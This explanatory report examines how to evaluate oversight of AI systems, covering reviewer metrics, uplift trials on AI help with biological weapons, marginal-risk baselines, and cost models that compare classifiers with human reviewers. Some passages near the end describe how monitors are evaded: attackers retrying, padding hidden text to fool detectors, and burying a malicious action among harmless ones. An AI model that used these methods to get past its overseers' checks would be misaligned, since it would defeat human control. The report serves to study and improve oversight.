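| Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | How often they accept a wrong output after seeing the system's answer, compared with judging the case alone |
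| Overseers can disregard or override an output | Share of harmful outputs that they override, and share of sound ones |
| Overseers can stop the system | Time from the first sign of trouble to a complete stop |

Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate the AI system is, but this accuracy doesn't measure how often its overseers catch mistakes. A hiring system could be right 95% of the time while the person checking it approved all of its errors.

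The word "effectively" may give a regulator grounds to object to such a reviewer, but it doesn't define how well a reviewer must perform. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight, and each needs its own comparison. If people only have to take over when the system fails, the baseline is a failure that nobody handles. If they have to detect errors, the test is how many they find. The most demanding goal is for people and the system together to do better than either alone, which requires testing each alone as well as together.

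An amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards before the duties apply. Those standards could require companies to report the overseers' miss rate and false-alarm rate on seeded cases, along with the same system's results without overseers.

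## Uplift trials and the choice of control group

How closely a developer needs to oversee an AI system depends partly on what people could do with it if nothing held them back. A common worry is that a chatbot could help someone without training to make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers measure this kind of help in uplift trials. They give one group a task and access to AI, give a control group the same task without it, and compare how often each succeeds:

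uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Uplift trials assign people to groups at random, which avoids the main problem with Anthropic's figures on flagged sessions, where users had chosen their own mode. But researchers still have to choose what the control group uses instead of the AI system being tested. It could be a search engine, a human adviser or last year's chatbot, and the same system would show a different uplift against each. Most control groups have the internet, which makes them more like an active control group in medicine than a placebo group.

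The best-known early trials, in 2024, tested written work. RAND, an American research organization, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). But the chatbots dated from the summer of 2023, and a trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 people and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4.

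### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Neither trial tested how well people could do hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025, when 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core workflow that used low-risk materials to simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which all participants took a four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 people had only the internet, and the organizers blocked AI on their devices and on the network. Neither group could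 post on forums or message anyone for help. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so these figures alone are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

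On individual tasks, people with AI did better on four of the five, by 3 to 14 percentage points, and slightly worse on the other, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also did better at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent: someone who gives up early in a task counts as missing every later step too. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

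The trial was too small given how few people finished. The organizers had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

A task can also be too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten succeeded, chance would still favor the AI group at least this strongly about a quarter of the time. The team concluded that the control group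 found the task too manageable for the trial to reveal much uplift. But an expert had helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

### Benchmarks and forecasts

Before Active Site's trial, benchmarks had suggested more danger than the trial found. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices would complete the workflow with AI and 12% without it. Both predictions were much too high.

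The benchmark and trial results are consistent because they make different comparisons. The benchmark compares a model with an expert on questions that experts wrote. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never gave it a picture, and people who used it more did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyze. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have.

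The models were also part of the problem. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the models often gave incorrect advice in transcripts from the trial. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore a useful record of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025, but it probably understates what they could do now.

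### One score and three comparators

Scale AI and its partners tested novices on computer-based biology tasks and reached a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight benchmarks and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

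Zhang and colleagues also compared these novices with experts and with AI models working alone. On one benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 41.3%. The table compares that score with each comparator's.

| Comparator | Score | Lead of novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 10.4% | 30.9 points |
| Experts with the internet only | 31.0% | 10.3 points |
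| Models working alone (average) | 41.1% | 0.2 points |

Of the three comparisons, only the one with other novices measures uplift. It shows that AI greatly increased what untrained people could achieve on this test.

Comparing novices with experts tests whether AI can make up for missing training. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, which suggests that lack of knowledge now protects the public less than it did. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. An expert with bad intentions could use AI, so these results don't show that novices have caught up with today's experts.

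Comparing novices with AI to models alone shows whether the novices contributed anything. On this benchmark they added almost nothing, and on another they scored 25.3% with AI while models alone scored 49.2%. These novices, like many of the participants in Recchia's experiments, would have done better to copy the model's answers. The gap also suggests that the measured uplift is too low for someone who has learned when to trust the model. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, though a few participants had found some of the questions online, which may have helped.

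In one long task, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate this result. Still, finding the right source may be a large part of what AI does for a novice, and a trial whose control group already has the source will show little uplift.

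The most likely reason this study found so much more uplift than the laboratory trial is that the tasks were different. A novice can score well on a test by passing on a chatbot's answers, but in a laboratory the novice still has to do the work. Active Site's main measure was also stricter, because failing any one of three tasks meant failing altogether. The models and control groups don't explain the difference, since both studies used models from around mid-2025 and compared them with using the internet without AI. Safeguards don't explain it either, since Active Site had the safety classifiers turned off. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that AI had made expert knowledge much easier to get by 2025, but that turning this knowledge into practical success was still hard.

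The results on the written benchmarks come from only ten people, who had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between having AI and not having it. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks.

### What the control group may use

"Internet only" used to be a clear description of a control group, but search engines now display answers written by AI. Active Site blocked these, and Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search tab without them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. It mainly concerns benchmarks, but its preliminary guidance on uplift trials covers AI in search engines, participants who use AI after hours, and control groups limited to the online resources of 2023.

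People in a control group who use AI anyway contaminate the comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug by themselves, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Let p₁ be the success rate with AI, p₀ the rate without it, and c the share of the control group that secretly uses AI and benefits fully. Then:

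measured uplift = p₁ − [(1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁] = (1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

If 30% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, the uplift is 20 points, but a trial in which half the control group cheated by using AI would measure only 10. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI admitted using it occasionally. Even if all four got the full benefit of AI, they would reduce the measured uplift by only about 5%, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but cheating would have to be widespread to hide a large effect.

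Paskov's interviewees suggest locked-down laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the trial for participants who admit to cheating. Long, realistic trials are the hardest to protect from cheating because participants go home every day. Researchers also can't hide which group participants are in, so participants' expectations may affect how hard they try.

AI use in the control group spoils a trial only if the trial is meant to compare AI with no AI. A developer who wants to know what a new model adds to the tools people already use needs a control group that can use those tools, including existing AI.

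| What the control group may use | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| The internet with all AI blocked | How much does AI add to what people could do without it? |
| The ordinary internet, including AI answers in search results | How much does a chatbot add to what anyone sees when searching? |
| The best AI models already available | How much would this new model add? |
| Online resources from 2023 | How much have newer tools added since then? |

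A developer who limits the control group to tools available in 2023 needs to say whether that includes ChatGPT, which was already public that year. The trial measures the effect of AI in general if the control group can't use ChatGPT, and progress since the early chatbots if it can.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a sentence template that makes the control group hard to leave out. For Active Site, the sentence would read roughly as follows: among novices attempting the core workflow, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate by 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet without AI, over eight weeks. Without the comparison, a reader might mistake the result for evidence about how much next year's model will add to this year's. The guidelines also call for a stricter significance threshold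 than usual (p < 0.005) for claims of a new effect.

The Amazon-led study by Gupta and colleagues shows how two standards can lead to different verdicts on one model. Before the model's release, people with little training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. By one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level in all four areas. But when the team compared the plans with those of people who had only a traditional search engine, it confirmed material uplift in just one area, radiological.

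The study had three groups. One planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and used it to revise on the second. The first-day comparison measures how much the model helps people write a plan. The team measured how much it helps them improve one by comparing the third group's revised plans with its originals. That comparison is weaker because nobody spent a second day revising without the model, and a second day might have improved the plans anyway. Bringing the control group back for that day would have solved the problem.

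### A baseline that rises with every release

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because nobody can estimate the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe with much confidence.

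Some of these baselines change over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes fixed historical standards from marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar distinction between a baseline without modern AI and one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. With the second kind, every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable, a problem one of Paskov's interviewees compared to a frog not noticing the water getting hotter.

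Suppose an untrained person has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2023, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.2:

chance after n releases = 1% × 1.2ⁿ

A rule that allows increases of up to 25% over the best available model would approve every release, and after ten releases the chance would be 6.2%. A rule that raises the alarm when the chance has doubled since 2023 would do so at the fourth release.

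Uplift trials would probably miss these small steps. To detect an increase from 6% to 7.2% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group, nearly 90 times as many as Active Site had. A developer who ran a small trial before every release could truthfully report no significant uplift each time, even as the risk multiplied. A trial against a fixed baseline is more useful here because the accumulated effect eventually becomes large enough to detect.

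By October 2025, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all referred, more or less explicitly, to risk relative to competitors. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company may decide to weaken its own, reasoning that dangerous users can go to the rival, so strict safeguards would cost money and prevent little harm. OpenAI says if it did this, it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

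Williams and colleagues object that a company can't easily verify how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms also grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models with different strengths. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that standards could weaken across the whole industry. The AI companies' rule lets them compare themselves with the least careful developer. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

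Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If people can already download an equally capable model and run it on their own computers, nobody can recall it, and holding back a similar model would achieve little. A rival's model that runs only on the rival's servers is a weaker justification for release, because the rival could still restrict it. To decide whether the public needs more protection from AI in general, a government needs to know the total increase in risk since before AI, not just the marginal risk.

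A trial with three groups could measure both. For example, if 6% of people succeed without AI, 14% with the best available model and 16% with a new one, the new model adds two points over the best available model and ten over no AI. A third group would need more participants, but the co-author writing for METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. Time is a bigger obstacle, since companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models appeared during the trial. The co-author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks used between trials. This wouldn't work for models that people can download, because the developer would have to be able to tighten a model's safeguards after its release.

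### Comparing experts with themselves

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with training knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a better model is likely to help experts before it helps novices. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts may have been getting dangerous help for years. Some past attackers had scientific training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

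The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, that would be about 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. For the two groups to pose equal risk, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. The gap could be that large if novices almost never succeed, so a reassuring result for novices doesn't show that the risk from experts is low.

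Experts are harder to study, because they differ so much that a small trial could easily put most of the best ones in one group. The critics' answer is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, and half of them start with AI. If r is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks, then under simple assumptions:

people needed in a crossover trial / people needed in a two-group trial = (1 − r) / 2

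If each expert works both with and without AI, and their scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8, 20 experts would give as precise an answer as 200 split between two groups. The tasks must be different enough that what people learn from AI in one doesn't help them in the other. Recruiting would still be difficult, and success is hard to define for original research.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

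METR ran a trial, with data from February to June 2025, that compared experienced programmers' work with AI to their own work without it. It enlisted 16 developers, as Fortune reported, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The developers worked on open-source projects they knew well and expected AI to speed them up, but they took about 20% longer with it.

The control condition in this trial was realistic, since the developers could still do their jobs without AI. That was changing by August 2025, when METR began a follow-up with more developers and newer tools (METR, 2026). Many more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR concluded that the results were unreliable.

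The people who refuse are probably those whom AI helps most, so leaving them out makes the benefit look smaller. Suppose AI saves 50 developers 10% of their time and another 50 developers 50%, an average of 30%. If 40 of the developers who would save 50% refuse to join, the average among the remaining 60 is about 17%. Randomly assigning tasks doesn't correct this, because these developers refuse before the tasks are assigned. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

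For these programmers, working without AI is no longer a realistic alternative, so an employer choosing tools for them needs to compare a new model with the one they use now. Programming without AI is still a useful fixed baseline for measuring how much AI has changed the work, but METR's experience suggests that this comparison gets harder to make every year. Researchers who will want that baseline later would do well to measure it now, as Active Site did for novices in the laboratory.

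One of Paskov's interviewees suggests using product launches instead. Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If they choose the order at random, the customers still waiting form a control group, and nobody has to volunteer to give anything up. But those customers would usually still have the previous model, so the trial would measure what the new model adds rather than what AI adds overall.

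## Calculating which arrangement does better

A check that catches more dangerous actions can still be the worse choice if it costs more than the harm it prevents. To compare arrangements fairly, a company can estimate its total loss under each one:

expected loss = harm from missed cases + cost of false alarms + cost of running the check

Suppose an AI agent takes N actions, and a share b of them (the base rate) are dangerous. The check misses a share m of the dangerous actions and flags a share f of the harmless ones. If each miss does harm H, each false alarm costs F, and running the check costs C, then:

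expected loss = N × b × m × H + N × (1 − b) × f × F + C

All the costs have to be in the same unit. Hours of labor are convenient, because most of the cost of human review is time.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Anthropic's tests supply three of the rates: ordinary users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the auto mode classifier catches 89% and flags 0.4% of harmless actions. The other inputs are assumptions:

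- One action in 1,000 is dangerous.
- Ordinary users spend five seconds on each prompt and raise no false alarms.
- Each of the classifier's false alarms wastes five minutes of someone's time, and its computing cost is negligible.
- A careful reviewer spends two minutes on each action, catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms.

Five minutes is probably too high an estimate for a false alarm, because Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way to do the task. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which measured how AI supervisors affect agents' work, also found that false alarms had little effect, since stepping in on runs that would have succeeded anyway changed the results by less than one point.

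| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Hours spent | Total loss if a miss costs 100 hours | Total loss if a miss costs 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary users | 8.6 | 0 | 14 | 878 | 8,654 |
| Classifier | 1.1 | 40 | 3 | 113 | 1,103 |
| Careful reviewer | 0.5 | 0 | 333 | 383 | 833 |

On these figures the classifier beats ordinary users however much a miss costs, because it misses fewer dangerous actions and takes less time. The choice between the classifier and the careful reviewer depends on the harm. The reviewer takes 330 more hours and catches 0.6 more dangerous actions, so the two break even at:

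330 / 0.6 = 550 hours per missed action

Carefully reviewing everything is therefore worthwhile only if one missed action would cost more than about $55,000 (550 hours of labor at $100 an hour). Losing a company's live database could easily cost that much, but deleting a file that somebody can restore in ten minutes would not.

Careful review loses less time than no check if a miss causes more than 35 hours of harm. A company that made only this comparison would adopt careful review if a miss caused 100 hours of harm, and would lose 270 more hours per 10,000 actions than it would with the classifier.

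An ideal comparator is also useful in this calculation. A reviewer who never missed anything would catch 1.1 more dangerous actions than the classifier, and would break even if preventing a miss were worth 300 hours. If it is worth less than that, the company can reject careful review of everything without knowing how good its reviewers are. Above that, the company needs to know, because a reviewer who catches 90% breaks even only at 3,300 hours, and one who catches less than 89% is worse than the classifier however much preventing a miss is worth.

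### When danger is rarer

If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, an agent takes about a million actions for every ten dangerous ones. The classifier still misses 1.1 of those ten, but it now raises about 4,000 false alarms, which waste 333 hours. Careful review takes more than 33,000 hours. It does better than the classifier only if each missed action wastes more than 55,000 hours, a hundred times the previous break-even. If each missed action wastes less than about 37 hours, even the classifier does worse than no check.

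Almost every flag is now false. The share of flags that are real is:

b × (1 − m) / [b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f]

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 18% of the actions the classifier flags are dangerous. That share falls to 0.2%, or about one in 450, if only one action in 100,000 is dangerous.

Changing other inputs also moves the break-even between the careful reviewer and the classifier:

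| Change to the example | Break-even harm per missed action |
|---|---|
| None | 550 hours |
| The classifier misses 17%, as it did in March | 275 hours |
| One action in 100,000 is dangerous | 55,000 hours |
| One in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% | 27,500 hours |
| The classifier does as badly as it did on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 22 hours |

Published tests often hide the effect of the base rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the detectors they tested themselves gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, however, only 7.6% of its flags would be real, and at 0.1% only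 0.4% would be. The share of real flags also depended on the kind of harmless session. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks.

The base rate can change which policy is best. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assigns a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that the guard should block, 5 for letting through one that needs approval, and 1 for a false alarm. Its test set contains 125 actions, of which 31 should be blocked and 52 need approval. On that set, the total penalty would be 1,810 for letting everything through and 73 for sending everything to a person. If instead one action in 1,000 should be blocked and the rest are safe, the total penalty would be 50 for letting all 1,000 through and about 1,000 for sending them all to a person.

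The careful reviewer's 95% catch rate is also optimistic when dangerous actions are rare. At one in 100,000, someone working full time would see one about every 20 months. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how people miss more bad cases when bad cases are rare. The true break-even is therefore probably higher than 55,000 hours.

### Published cost models

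Several published models give much the same rule. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides the time an AI tool saves by the increase in the error rate to get the "break-even defect cost". In one experiment, management consultants did a task that was too hard for GPT-4. Those who used GPT-4 after some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct.

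DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for a single decision. An AI agent should ask a person when:

chance that the agent is wrong > cost of asking / cost of an error

In the worked example, 1.1 dangerous actions get past the classifier for every 10,000 actions, a chance of 0.011% per action. Asking a person takes two minutes, so it is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 300 hours. The figure is the same for the perfect reviewer because the rule assumes that the person is always right.

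They also tested whether AI models follow such a rule by themselves. GPT-5 mini tended to act on its own answer once that answer was about 53% likely to be right, while GPT-5 nano tended to ask for help until the likelihood reached about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted how cautious it was, so a company can't assume that an agent will ask for help at the right moments.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds the possibility that errors spread. Its example is a purchasing agent that reads a misleading web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β a measure of how far errors spread, then:

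cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is less than c. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. For example, with h at 0.3 times c and β at 1.5, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. According to the book, nobody has estimated these quantities for a real deployment. The models therefore support the form of the calculation but not the numbers.

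### Sending only some actions to people

A company can combine the classifier and the careful reviewer, which the worked example treats as alternatives. Auto mode's quick first stage misses fewer overeager actions than the full system (6.6% compared with 17% in March) but flags 8.5% of harmless ones. A company could send everything the first stage flags to a careful reviewer, who would read about 860 actions instead of all 10,000.

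| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages of the classifier | 1.7 | 3 |
| First stage, then a careful reviewer for flagged actions | 1.1 | 29 |
| Careful reviewer for everything | 0.5 | 333 |

The combination takes the least total time of the three if a miss loses the company between about 44 and 490 hours. Without the combination, the company would switch to carefully reviewing everything once a miss lost it 275 hours. The exact limits are uncertain because the difference between 6.6% and 17% comes from only about five of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test.

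Letting people overrule a classifier can also make it less effective. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If users like them had the final say on every block, about 8.7 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through, nearly as many as with no classifier. People would probably take a warning more seriously than a routine prompt, but a company should test this before giving them the final say.

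Reviewers could also choose actions by how much harm those actions could do. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions affect live systems, and these include five of the ten dangerous ones. Reviewing only those 200 carefully takes less than seven hours and catches 0.3 more dangerous actions than the classifier would. The break-even falls from 550 hours to 22. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes themselves, provided the reviewers are as careful as the example assumes.

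Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar combination for US food benefits, where states with high error rates will soon have to pay part of the cost. In one arrangement, a statistical model ranks applications by risk and staff check the riskiest. In another, an AI system points staff to specific errors. Of 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more, ranking alone brought 25 below 6%, AI flags alone 19, and the two together 26. Where both methods worked, ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

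Some of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking an AI flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check takes ten minutes and corrects a real error half the time. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption tested, but no state has measured how well the AI system would work. The system also can't find income that an applicant never reported, so some errors need ordinary review.

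The number of flags has to match the number of people available to review them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a detector's threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 83 full-time reviewers, and a transcript probably takes longer than that.

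### What the calculation leaves out

Two checkers may miss the same things. If a careful reviewer reads everything alongside the classifier, either one can block an action, and their errors are unrelated, 0.55% of dangerous actions get past both (11% × 5%). If the reviewer misses only actions that the classifier also misses, 5% get past both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives these as the general limits, unless the checkers tend to miss different things. The break-even for adding the reviewer is about 320 hours at one limit and 560 at the other. In Anthropic's test, users and auto mode both missed 10.4% of the commands. Unrelated errors would have given 9.5%, and the maximum possible was 11.0%.

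Replacing the person with a second AI model might not avoid the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Attackers can change the error rates. If each attempt independently has an 11% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also learn what a detector relies on. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attackers' hidden text, one detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%, although they didn't check whether the longer attacks would still fool the agent. Attackers can exploit tired human reviewers too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones, and tired reviewers approved it 40% of the time under a policy that sent them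 most routine actions.

Averages are a poor guide when one miss could destroy a company or kill people. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous actions gets through is 69% with the classifier and 40% with the careful reviewer. Both are too high when the harm is irreparable. The sensible alternatives are to keep the agent away from anything it could damage that badly, or not to use it.

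The formula also assumes that catching a dangerous action prevents the harm. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that blocks commands before they run, but not for a monitor that raises an alarm during or after the work. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of 847 detection rules that flagged 86% of harmful coding sessions. Only 23% of those flags came within three steps after the harmful behavior began, so the rules gave a timely warning in about 20% of harmful sessions. Most of the other flags came before the agent had done anything wrong.

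Finally, the classifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate come from different tests of different versions of it, and the base rate and the careful reviewer are invented. The example shows how to do the calculation and which inputs matter most, but a company should not base its choice on the 550 hours.

### What a study should report

To let readers do this calculation with real numbers, a study of an oversight technique should report:

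- what it compared the technique with, including at least one alternative that somebody could use today;
- the miss rate and false-alarm rate of every arrangement on the same cases, and how many bad cases slipped past more than one checker;
- the time and money that each arrangement takes, including time spent on false alarms;
- the base rate in the test and in expected use, and what kinds of harmless cases the test included;
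- who the reviewers were, what they could see, how many cases they had already reviewed, and how reliable they thought the AI system was.

Overlapping errors are easy to leave out. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who use AI, no known reporting standard for clinical AI currently requires including them. Review time must also be measured separately, because accuracy doesn't predict it well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

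Lijo's own experiment shows why reviewers' beliefs belong on the list. An AI reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as 10 hours. It let no errors through when Lijo told it the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in errors. People may respond differently, but a catch rate measured on reviewers who expect errors may not hold for reviewers who trust the system.

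The base rate may be the hardest number to obtain. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 1,000 requires checking about 3,000 actions and finding none dangerous. At two minutes per action, that takes 100 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 10,000 hours. Researchers who can't check that many actions can still report the break-even harm for several plausible base rates, and a company can use the result for the rate closest to its own experience.
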